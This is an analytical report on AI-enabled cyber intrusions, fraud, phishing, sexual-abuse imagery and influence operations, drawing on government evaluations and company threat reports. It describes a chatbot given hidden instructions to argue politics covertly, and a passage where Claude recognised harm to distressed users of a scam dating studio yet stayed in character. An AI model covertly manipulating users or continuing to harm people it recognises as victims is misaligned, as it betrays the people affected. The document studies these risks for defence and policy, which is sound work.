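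Twelve successes in twelve attempts are consistent with a true success rate as low as about three in four, which would still be very high. But the conditions were favourable, because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and an error in the set-up gave the model a head start. A company with a competent security team might have noticed the intruder and cut it off within those five hours. AISI's result shows that a model can get through a reasonably secure network on its own, but not how often it would succeed against people who were trying to stop it.

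Some evidence comes from live systems. A commentary for the defence think tank RUSI cites a Stanford study in which an agent outperformed most human professionals in certain kinds of penetration test on working business networks. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems over the summer of 2026, during what were meant to be security evaluations. The systems had ordinary faults, so most of the models could get in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys.

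AI's ability to carry out cyber tasks has grown faster than forecast. AISI measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need, and estimates the length of task that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months, and two models then beat that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, the newer rate would multiply the length by nearly 6, compared with 2.8 at the earlier rate.

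This capability is also spreading beyond a few American companies. In July 2026 AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One benchmark in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives a model a software flaw and measures whether it can turn the flaw into a complete working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for leading US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

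That reassurance was out of date in less than five months. On 8 December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's next model, which is open-weight, had matched Anthropic's closed model from June on three new ranges with stronger security measures. Neither model completed the hardest range. Kimi K3.1 Pro trails the best closed models by only a few months. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reported that each successful attack cost about $42.

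### Attacks on real victims

The attackers described in Anthropic's September report did extensive damage with weaker models than the ones AISI tested in December. None of the intrusions involved Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable.

The espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations and copied mail records from at least eight. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. When security companies learn to recognise a group's malware, the group normally has to spend time and money building a replacement, which is one of the main ways defenders slow attackers down. This group used AI agents to rebuild its malware automatically.

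A second set of cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. In one attack, they went from a single stolen credential to full administrative control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they took login data covering more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. At a technology provider, they copied more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records. Despite using AI, one of them accidentally exposed his own server and several of his passwords.

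A group that included two undergraduates in China targeted about fifty organisations worldwide. Its AI agents searched for flaws in security products while their owners were away, and one workflow found more than a dozen possible, previously unreported flaws in a month. A different criminal, who had previously robbed hotel booking companies, attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. He hoped to gain access to an unreleased version of Claude, but every attempt to do so failed.

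Anthropic claims that such campaigns used to need many skilled operators. This is probably right about the lone activist, who copied about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign platform. It is harder to judge for the espionage group, because its methods and targets match those of a state service that was breaking into government systems long before it could use language models.

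A government agency sees different attacks than an AI provider does, including some by people who run open-weight models. In late September 2026, Martin wrote that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using agent software built for authorised security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Some attacks caused downtime, and others left intruders with a foothold inside a network (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*).

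The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new, and that their agents used tools a typical attacker already had. The agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, learned immediately from failure, and cost little to run. They were also noisy, so they were easy to detect, but the NCSC warned that future versions might be stealthier.

A rise in AI-assisted attacks mainly reflects more attackers using AI. But agents that are cheap to run and can work continuously also give existing attackers a reason to attack more often, and the NCSC expects them to do so. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, spoke in early November of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months.

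### Is AI only making known attacks faster and cheaper?

The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to help them pursue it faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale. That fits most of the evidence from real attacks. But speed and price can determine whether an attack succeeds, or whether anyone attempts it.

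One way AI could help attackers is by making them faster. Suppose a company needs 14 days to install the fix for a newly announced flaw, and attackers need 30 days to work out how to exploit it. The company is safe because it installs the fix first. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 3 days, the company is exposed for 11 days, even if the attack is of a familiar kind.

Price works in a similar way. For a criminal who wants money, an attack is worth attempting when

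(chance of success) × (gain from success) > (cost of the attempt)

Suppose a small firm would yield $10,000 and an attack on it has a 1 percent chance of working. The expected gain is $100, so the attack isn't worth $1,000 of skilled labour. At $50 an attempt, the firm becomes a profitable target, as do thousands like it. AISI recorded costs of about this size, though in simulations, and they are falling. The Decoder reported that one of AISI's range tests, at a fixed length, cost about $85 with one Claude model and $1.19 with the cheapest open-weight model, though the cheapest model may not succeed as often.

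Some evidence suggests that AI does more than make attacks faster and cheaper, because it can also help find flaws that nobody knew about. In the past, finding such flaws in well-tested software took rare expertise, so they were mostly available to states and to criminals who could pay for them. Mythos Preview has found thousands of serious ones, according to NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*. The Chinese group's agents found several in a major security product, and the group confirmed them in its own laboratory. The lone activist used an undocumented flaw to take over at least four websites. In AISI's December test, the models also found routes that the test's designers had not planted.

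Human researchers have always found unknown flaws, so for a state that already employs them, AI has largely just made an old activity cheaper. But the students and the activist would probably have had no such help without AI.

The NCSC's finding and the laboratory results are therefore compatible. Most of the AI-assisted attacks the NCSC has seen exploit old weaknesses, perhaps because these are plentiful and attackers don't need anything better. Anthropic thinks that commentators worry too much about AI discovering new flaws in bulk and too little about how it helps attackers throughout an intrusion. But the newest models can do more than most attackers currently use them for, so current attacks understate what AI can contribute.

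### Defenders have the same tools

Penetration testing exists because attack and defence use the same skills, and AI models can also serve both. AISI ran several models against a copy of its own research platform for two weeks, and its staff found and fixed several real faults. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, from AISI and the NCSC, recommends using AI to strengthen systems before an attack and to detect intruders.

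The clearest sign that defenders are using AI is the number of software flaws being found. Horne says large technology companies now fix hundreds in one update. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand in one month in autumn 2026. In early November, Martin reported that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

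That rise may still come. If attackers exploited a steady 1 percent of recorded flaws, for example, a doubling of the total from 50,000 to 100,000 would raise the number exploited from 500 to 1,000. However, recorded flaws have usually been reported so that the maker can fix them. Much of the surge consists of flaws that already existed and that attackers can no longer rely on, at least against organisations that install the fixes.

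Installing security patches is the slow part. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to favour attackers for now. His argument starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that all offensive problems are technical. Defenders have other problems too. A hospital can't let an agent restart its machines whenever it finds something to repair, and a bank can't let one shut down payments on a false alarm. An intruder loses little if an agent crashes a stranger's server. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* accepts that defenders cannot use AI as attackers do, but says they can still do much with it.

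For now, defenders have some advantages that do not depend on AI. They can detect most of these noisy agents early, and the NCSC says established good practice would prevent nearly everything it has observed. Those advantages may not last. The agency described AISI's December result as a significant step up in capability. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarises the agency's advice to organisations as exposing less to the internet and installing security fixes within hours.

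## How does AI help fraudsters, impersonators and makers of sexual abuse images?

AI directly produces the messages, calls and images used in scams, impersonation and sexual abuse, and one person can use it against thousands of others. In a romance scam, or a fake call from a company's chief executive, persuasion is most of the crime because the victim sends the money, whereas an intruder who sends a phishing email still has to get through the network afterwards. A fake nude photograph takes even less further work, because making it already wrongs the person it depicts and anyone with a phone can pass it on.

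Fraud requires knowledge of how a scheme works and the labour to carry it out. Fraudsters have to find targets, write to them in their own language, reply at all hours and sometimes show a face or imitate a voice. A model could help with either, but the evidence that it helps is much stronger for the labour.

### Advice on committing fraud

In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), AISI tested how much useful advice 14 models give on committing romance scams, impersonating a chief executive and stealing identities. Police and policy specialists checked the scenarios. Each conversation had 12 fixed questions, two for each stage of the crime, from planning it to reaching more victims. The team varied how skilled the criminal seemed and whether the questions made a criminal purpose explicit. The tests produced 20,088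 scored evaluations.

Another model graded the answers on two six-point scales. The first measured whether a criminal could use the answer as it stood. On this scale, 88.5 percent of answers scored 1 or 2, meaning that the tested model refused or offered only generalities, while 5.6 percent contained material ready for immediate use. The second scale measured whether the answer went beyond what a person could find with a basic web search, and 67.5 percent did not.

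A refusal gets the lowest mark, so safeguards lower these figures. Two of the fourteen models were "uncensored" versions, which other developers had retrained to stop refusing. They gave ready-to-use material in 22.5 percent of answers, about four times the overall rate. But both were small models, so the study doesn't show what a leading model would offer without its safeguards. All fourteen are also at least a year old. For the comparison with web searches, the specialists judged what a search would probably find, without anyone running one.

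The main result is still believable, because confidence tricks are old and widely described, including in the warnings that banks send their customers. A fraudster who asks a chatbot how a romance scam works is requesting something close to common knowledge.

The models' refusals suggest that AI might help more with scams that rely on persuasion than with identity theft. When the questions admitted a criminal purpose, models refused almost everything about identity theft, which involved technical requests, but were slightly more forthcoming about the two scams that rely on persuasion. Mai and colleagues think the line between legitimate and harmful requests is less clear for those scams. For example, a warm message to a lonely stranger looks the same whether or not the sender is a scammer.

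The graders gave credit for usable drafts, so the study covers a little of the labour as well as the advice. But it did not test the drafts on victims or require models to keep up a conversation for a month.

### Phishing emails tailored to the reader

Phishing is easier to study than most fraud because researchers can send harmless imitations and count how many people click. Ordinary phishing messages are the same for everyone, while spear phishing messages mention the recipient's own work, colleagues or interests. Writing them used to require researching each recipient.

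Two experiments compared AI with people at phishing. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) divided 101 participants among four kinds of email. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) targeted 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. The table gives the share who clicked.

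| Type of email | 101 participants | 7,741 university employees |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 12% | – |
| Generic, written by a person | – | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | – | 3.7% |
| Personalised by an expert | 54% | 24.2% |
| Personalised by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personalised by AI with human help | 56% | – |

The two experiments produced conflicting results on whether AI can match an expert. The smaller experiment had only about 25 people per group, so the true gap between AI and the experts could be more than 20 percentage points in either direction. The larger one is better evidence of what happens in a workplace, although its expert figure comes from a single researcher and 99 delivered emails. Its AI emails also came from freely available models that the researchers ran themselves, and stronger models might have done better.

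At the university, generic AI emails did no better than a generic email written by a person, so fluent writing alone made no difference. Emails did better when the sender had looked up each recipient. The expert did this well but took seven minutes per email, or 11 hours and 40 minutes for 100 emails, which produced 24 clicks. The AI system emailed 3,310 people at about three cents each and got 330 clicks, or roughly one for every 30 cents. Each of its emails was less than half as likely to get a click as the expert's, but it got nearly fourteen times as many clicks in total.

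Czybik and colleagues say that personalisation by AI almost tripled the click rate. That probably overstates the effect, because only people with public information online could receive personalised emails, while most of the generic ones went to people without any. The team also sent generic emails to smaller groups, 600 people in all, who did have public information. Click rates in those groups ranged from 3.3 to 7.6 percent, so the gain for comparable people was probably less than threefold. The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which should have lowered the click rates, but it also let the emails past its spam filter, which should have raised them.

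More personal detail does not always make an email more convincing. At the university, the people with the most public information were the least likely to click. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) asked 180 American workers to judge AI-written emails that they knew to be fake. When an email mentioned only their workplace, they said they would open the link 31.9 percent of the time. That rose to 43.0 percent when the model was also given their name, job, duties, a coworker and a shared project. But wrong details gave the emails away. One participant spotted a fake because it mentioned lesson plans, which were not part of the job. Survey answers may also differ from what people do with a full inbox.

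As with intrusions, low cost changes who is worth targeting. Heiding and colleagues estimated that automation could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. Mai and colleagues cite another study in which AI-written phishing emails deceived 11 percent of older volunteers. That rate would be a poor return on an expert's time, but it is an excellent return when the attack costs only a few cents.

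Defenders can also use AI to detect phishing cheaply. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, check 381 emails for phishing. It classified 97 percent of them correctly and raised no false alarms.

### Conversations that last for weeks

Some frauds take far more labour than writing an email. In romance baiting, a scammer builds a friendship or romance over weeks, then steers the victim towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminal syndicates run many of these scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where they force trafficked people to write the messages.

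For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such operations, most of them trafficking survivors. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff made first contact with victims or built their trust, almost entirely by text and often from a script. Senior staff then took over to extract the money.

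From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 people they interviewed in this period said that workers used ChatGPT every day to translate messages, adjust their tone and draft replies from the chat history. Operators also commonly swapped faces on brief video calls so that the person on screen matched the photographs. But none of the interviewees described a scam that AI ran from beginning to end. Insiders said the main reason was that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model.

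That comparison may not hold for long as models get cheaper, but it shows how much AI's benefit to fraudsters depends on the resources they already have. A syndicate with hundreds of captive workers already has the labour, so AI mainly saves it money and lets the same workers write in more languages. A lone fraudster without that workforce stands to gain much more.

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI could build trust. Twenty-two people completed a week of text conversations with two partners, one human and one AI, believing both were human. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. Forty-six percent agreed when the AI asked and 18 percent when the human did. Participants reported more trust in the AI, which one described as "a very good listener", and sent it well over two-thirds of their messages.

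The difference in compliance is about six people, since 46 percent of 22 is ten and 18 percent is four. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who chatted as part of their working day. The researchers acknowledge that a practised scammer might have done better. Nobody asked the participants for money, and they had signed up to talk to strangers. The experiment is decent evidence that an AI can pass as a friend for a week, but much weaker evidence that it would outperform a professional scammer.

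Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as having only human users. Over two weeks in April, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 real users. The users had to buy credits to keep the conversations going. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in that time. If a person had spent one minute on each, the work would have taken about 39,000 hours, or two weeks of full-time work for nearly 500 people.

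The studio still hired some humans, and mixed in roughly one real profile for every three that Claude ran. These workers took live video calls and followed users back on social media, which Claude couldn't do, and so reassured users who had begun to doubt that they were talking to a real person. Another AI model suggested replies for the workers to tap.

Such a scheme is hard to detect from the messages. Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and nothing in the conversations revealed how the studio made its money. In a few cases, including some where users mentioned serious illness or distress, the model's reasoning identified the harm, but the model stayed in character. Popular safety filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations that Gressel and colleagues ran through them.

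An earlier threat report from Anthropic (2025) described a smaller predecessor to the business, a romance scam bot that wrote dating-app messages for other scammers to send.

### Borrowed voices and faces

A fraudster could have hired someone to do most of the work in these cases, but would have had trouble finding anyone, at any price, who could imitate a particular person's voice, such as that of a company's finance director or somebody's grandson. Voice cloning makes this possible for people with no talent for mimicry. The uplift is large because they had almost no ability to do it before.

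Researchers have also combined language models with artificial voices so that the software can hold a phone conversation by itself. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes one such system, ViKing, which obtained sensitive information at substantial rates in controlled experiments. Earlier studies of these systems mostly measured whether the calls worked and what they cost. They did not test whether the people who answered could tell that the voice was artificial. This matters for defence because advice to listen for a robotic voice doesn't help if people can't hear the difference.

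AISI's fraud evaluation tested only text, so it covered none of this. Its finding of little uplift therefore excludes the kind of impersonation that fraudsters are least able to do without AI.

### How much of the money can be traced to AI?

Americans reported $20.877 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025, 26 percent more than the year before. For the first time, the centre counted complaints that mentioned AI separately. It received 22,364 of these, with losses of $893 million, according to PPC Land. They made up about 2 percent of all complaints and 4 percent of reported losses.

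Most of those losses came from investment scams. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that AI-linked cases accounted for $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams. IC3 also lists losses for two other crimes that depend on impersonation: $3 billion for business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as a manager or supplier, and $929 million for confidence and romance scams. These two totals include cases with and without AI.

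The average AI-linked complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Investment scams account for about 70 percent of the AI-linked losses, and they take large sums from each victim whether or not the scammer uses AI, so the higher average doesn't show that AI makes a fraud twice as lucrative.

The $893 million could be too low or too high as a measure of AI-assisted fraud. The FBI warned that the figure may be an undercount. If all the operations that Gressel and colleagues learned about use ChatGPT every day, many victims of romance baiting have received AI-written messages without knowing it. But a victim may also mention AI because the scammer was selling a fake AI trading tool, a scam that needs no AI.

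None of this measures uplift. Total losses rose by about $4.3 billion in a year, and even if all the recorded AI-linked losses were new and caused by AI, they would account for only about a fifth of that rise. The rest came from something else, or from AI use that nobody noticed. Losses rose especially fast among older people. AARP, an American organisation for older people, reports that those aged 60 and over lost $7.7 billion, about 60 percent more than in 2024, but that total also covers all kinds of fraud.

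### Sexual images of adults

A fake sexual image can humiliate the person in it even if every viewer knows that it is fake, and the maker needs no reply, payment or password from the victim.

Before image generators, making a convincing fake took skill with editing software or money to hire someone who had it. "Nudification" apps now let a novice turn an ordinary photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Novices could make almost nothing like this before, so the gain is clear without a trial. The apps also put more people at risk. Celebrities were always targets because someone would make the effort to fake images of them, but an app makes it just as easy to target a colleague, a classmate or a former partner.

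For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 43 specialists in online harm, in fields including child safety, harassment and scams. The specialists agreed that AI greatly increases the scale and speed of attacks and makes harmful content easier to create. This is expert opinion rather than measurement, but for images it matches what the tools plainly do.

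Adult victims are hard to count because many never learn that an image of them exists, and others do not report it. Surveys also often use broader categories. For example, Kelley and colleagues cite a finding that about 48 percent of people worldwide have experienced online hate or harassment, a category that includes insults and threats as well as intimate images.

Offenders also use fake images for extortion. To blackmail a stranger with a nude picture, they once had to steal one or coax the victim into sending it. Now they can generate one from a photograph on a social media profile. The threat can work even when both sides know the image is fake, because the victim's family or school may not. Financial losses are a poor measure of the harm, since a frightened teenager may suffer badly without paying anything. Extortion is not among the ten costliest types of crime in IC3's list for 2025,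 the tenth of which caused $282 million in losses.

An EU ban on AI nudification apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced. The EU added the ban to its AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, through an amendment in force since July. The ban should be most useful against businesses that sell such apps openly, since authorities can identify them. It will be less effective against people who run open-weight image models at home.

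### Child sexual abuse material

Child sexual abuse material means sexual images of anyone under 18. The definition that Kelley and colleagues use includes images that do not look like photographs. Some AI images are altered pictures of real children, some of whom have already been abused. Others show children who do not exist. These images also do harm, because investigators may spend days trying to find and rescue a child who isn't real while real children wait for help.

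The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and has it removed, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. The charity counts only what its analysts find, so more searching might explain part of the 260-fold rise, but hardly all of it. Video generators improved a great deal over the same period.

In the United States, technology companies report suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Kelley and colleagues note that it received more than 20 million reports in 2024. NCMEC linked about 67,000 of that year's reports to generative AI, up from 4,700 in 2023. That was about 0.3 percent of the total, although reviewers cannot always tell whether someone used AI to make an image. Report counts also don't measure the number of images or offenders, since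 one report can contain many files and many reports can concern the same file.

AI-generated images weaken the main method of detecting sexual abuse images. In the past, the same few hundred thousand images circulated repeatedly. Once a reviewer had identified one, software could compute a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, and platforms could use it to block every later copy. A newly generated image has no fingerprint on file, so a person or a program has to recognise it as abuse material.

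Kelley and colleagues describe how one viral meme in 2023 brought NCMEC its first day with a million reports. Staff could cope only because software grouped the copies. The fear is that AI could produce a similar number of images, each one different, so that the software could not group them. The people who review the material would then have to look at far more of it, and this work already takes a heavy emotional toll.

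### Testing when the output is illegal

AISI could study fraud by collecting and reading thousands of model answers. If a team did the same with child abuse images, every successful attempt would create illegal material. Storing the images for graders or sending them to an outside expert could be a further offence. Possessing or producing such material is a crime in most of the world, and Kelley and colleagues cite a 2023 count that found it illegal in all but ten countries.

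This rules out most of the usual methods. Red teaming and benchmarks depend on the model producing the output, and a human uplift study would require volunteers to commit the crime.

Testers can still lawfully send a model a written request and record whether it refuses, provided the system cannot go on to make an image. They can also check training data against the fingerprints of known abuse images and remove any matches before training. But a refusal does not show whether the model could make the image, which is what matters most for an open-weight model. Removing the matches lowers the risk but does not eliminate it, because a model may still be able to make abuse images by combining things it learned from lawful pictures.

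The law can make an exception for testers. In November 2025 the British government proposed allowing authorised bodies, including AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce this material. Such an exception has to be narrow, or offenders will claim to be testers, and it has to protect the staff who would see the results.

Tests involving adults face fewer legal obstacles. Where the law allows, researchers can photograph consenting adults and test whether an app will undress them in the photos, so they can measure what the app can do as well as what it refuses to do.

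## Does AI make influence operations and surveillance more effective?

An influence operation is a covert campaign to change what people think or do, usually through fake social media accounts, fake news sites or outlets that hide who pays for them. Governments run many of these campaigns, and some companies sell them to politicians and other clients. A fraudster can make a living if one person in a thousand pays, but a campaign that aims to swing an election has to influence many people, most of whom don't follow politics closely.

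Discussions of these campaigns often fail to separate how much content an operation produces, how many real people it reaches, and whether it changes what they believe or do. AI certainly helps with production. In one case from Anthropic's September 2026 report, a single operator in Bangladesh used a program to request fake news from Claude in fixed batches, producing at least 1,500 headlines and 300 full stories supporting one political party. Those counts don't show how many people the content reached.

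### How persuasive is a conversation with AI?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then gave new ratings. On average, the model moved ratings about 9.4 points towards that side, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. This doesn't mean that 9.4 percent of people changed sides.

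A conversation with GPT-4o changed people's views 41 percent more than a 200-word message by the same model, and 36 to 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained a month later. The researchers also tested what made models more persuasive.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| A March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Choosing the reply that a second model predicts will persuade best (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
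| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing in training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 |

Personal details helped phishing emails far more, perhaps because these emails have to seem to come from someone who knows the reader. The second row of the table matters most for malicious actors. Choosing replies this way raised a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive model that no provider can monitor.

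Methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Fact-checking rated 81 percent of the models' claims as accurate overall, but when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to pack in information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. The team estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift people's views by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among those who disagreed at the start, with nearly 30 percent of its claims inaccurate. The false claims themselves may not be what persuades people, since telling one model to invent its evidence produced more of them but no significant gain in persuasion.

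*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI models tried to persuade 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, which takes more commitment than changing an answer in a survey. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Of eight persuasion strategies, supplying facts about the issue worked best for changing opinions but worst for getting people to sign. An exploratory analysis found that the gain in signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. An influence operation might therefore be able to draw people to a protest without changing anyone's mind, though attending a protest takes much more effort than signing a petition.

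These experiments compared AI with no persuasion, so they don't measure how much AI adds to what a campaign could do with human staff. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) comes closer, because it compared Claude Opus 4.6 with expert human persuaders in text conversations about giving to charity. The share of people who donated was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI. For a campaign that can already hire skilled canvassers, the gain in persuasion is modest, and the saving in wages may matter more.

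### When nobody asked for the argument

Survey experiments pay people to sit through a political conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot mostly for their own purposes. They recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states and gave them four weeks to get used to a chatbot built for the study. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the same policy.

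The open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points towards the position the chatbot argued for. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by about 1 point (95 percent range −1.6 to 3.7). On a finer measure combining three questions, the covert effect was detectable but only about a tenth as large as the open one.

One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the covert group never saw it mentioned. That was after the team had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The effect on a whole population depends on how many people have the conversation:

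average effect = (share of people who have the conversation) × (effect on those who do)

If 1 percent of voters had a conversation that moved their support by 21 points, overall support would move by about 0.2 points, which could still decide a very close vote.

The rarity of the covert argument only partly explains its smaller effect. Even among people who received it, the estimated effect was about a fifth of the open conversation's. The covert mentions were brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend.

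The experiment covered only one policy, and a company willing to argue harder might achieve more, at greater risk of discovery. But the experiment imitated an actor in an unusually strong position, a company with a chatbot that people already used every week. A foreign propagandist must first get strangers to talk, and few people seem to be looking for political conversations with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which elections and voting accounted for about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections.

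### How far real operations reach

AI companies can rarely tell whether propaganda changed anyone's mind, but they can sometimes see how far it spread. Anthropic and OpenAI both use the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (content confined to one community on one platform) to 6. The table draws on Anthropic's September report and on three OpenAI reports from 2026: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*.

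| Operation | Output | Observed reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya (Anthropic) | Batches of 50 posts | No sign of real readers | 1 |
| Chinese campaign against US data centres (OpenAI) | Short comments and cartoons | Little or no engagement | 1 |
| French advertising agency (Anthropic) | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | Little engagement | 2 |
| Russian-run fake think tank (OpenAI) | Posts promoting its website | Few views, but 10,000 to 20,000 followers on typical Telegram channels | Low 3 |
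| Content farm linked to the Russian network Rybar (OpenAI) | Batches of comments in several languages | 57 to more than 150,000 views per post in one batch | High 3 |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic (Anthropic) | Scripts and posts for a local radio station | Daily FM broadcasts | 4 |

The Rybar case suggests that the text itself matters little. One prompt produced seven posts, and six of them appeared on X under different accounts. A post from an account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views, while one from an account with 827 followers got 57. OpenAI concluded that the size of each account's existing audience probably made the difference.

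State broadcasters also have an existing audience, and AI lets them fill airtime with fewer staff. Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media carried the material on radio or television. In the Central African case, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to prepare pro-Russian stories that listeners heard as ordinary local journalism. But a rating of 4 means only that mainstream media carried the content, whether or not anyone believed it.

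A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked the model to polish internal reports that contained unusually detailed figures. According to these reports, the user's unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 posts, less than 0.3 percent, received more than 300 shares or comments. OpenAI could not verify the numbers, but operators reporting to their superiors have little reason to understate their success.

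Political deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images of real people) play a small part in these cases. An Iranian operator cloned the voices of three writers for propaganda. A network that Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group, the People's Mojahedin Organization, spread a fabricated video attacking a member of Iran's former royal family. It also invented presenters with Persian voices and made them look like ordinary Iranians. Anthropic had no audience figures for any of this. A convincing fake released the night before an election might do more damage than thousands of posts, but neither company reports such a case, so this concern is based mostly on what the technology can do.

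### Do coordinated agents change the problem?

The low engagement and the field experiment both support the view that people overstate the danger of AI disinformation. Frontier Enterprise's *Chinese, Iranian hackers keep using AI to boost activities, says Google* covered findings from February 2026, when Google's analysts had not seen influence operations gain any capability that fundamentally changed the threat. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described hostile actors shifting towards "industrial-scale application" of generative models. That is evidence of heavier use, but the propaganda may still persuade few people.

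The opposing view is that these failures are limited to an older kind of operation, in which operators use fake accounts to repeat a message and hope somebody reads it. The repetition makes such operations easy to detect. The French agency's sites, for instance, published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. AI agents could give every account its own memory and style, and reply to anyone who answered. They could also start long conversations, which work so well in experiments, with people who believe they are talking to a fellow citizen.

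The network linked to the People's Mojahedin has gone furthest in this direction. Its members shared an AI agent with long-term memory, which could keep producing content without a person directing each session. The agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copied his style and held live political conversations with his contacts inside Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not know that AI was involved. The network did not have to find people willing to talk, because the contacts thought they were talking to someone they already knew. But Anthropic rated the operation only 2 on the Breakout Scale and could not tell whether the conversations changed anyone's views.

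The Chinese operation is weaker evidence for this view than it first appears. OpenAI's Ben Nimmo called it "industrialized", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). Yet it depended on hundreds of human operators, including 300 in one province, who used AI alongside older methods. So far, the public cases provide much clearer evidence that agents are replacing staff than that they are winning larger audiences.

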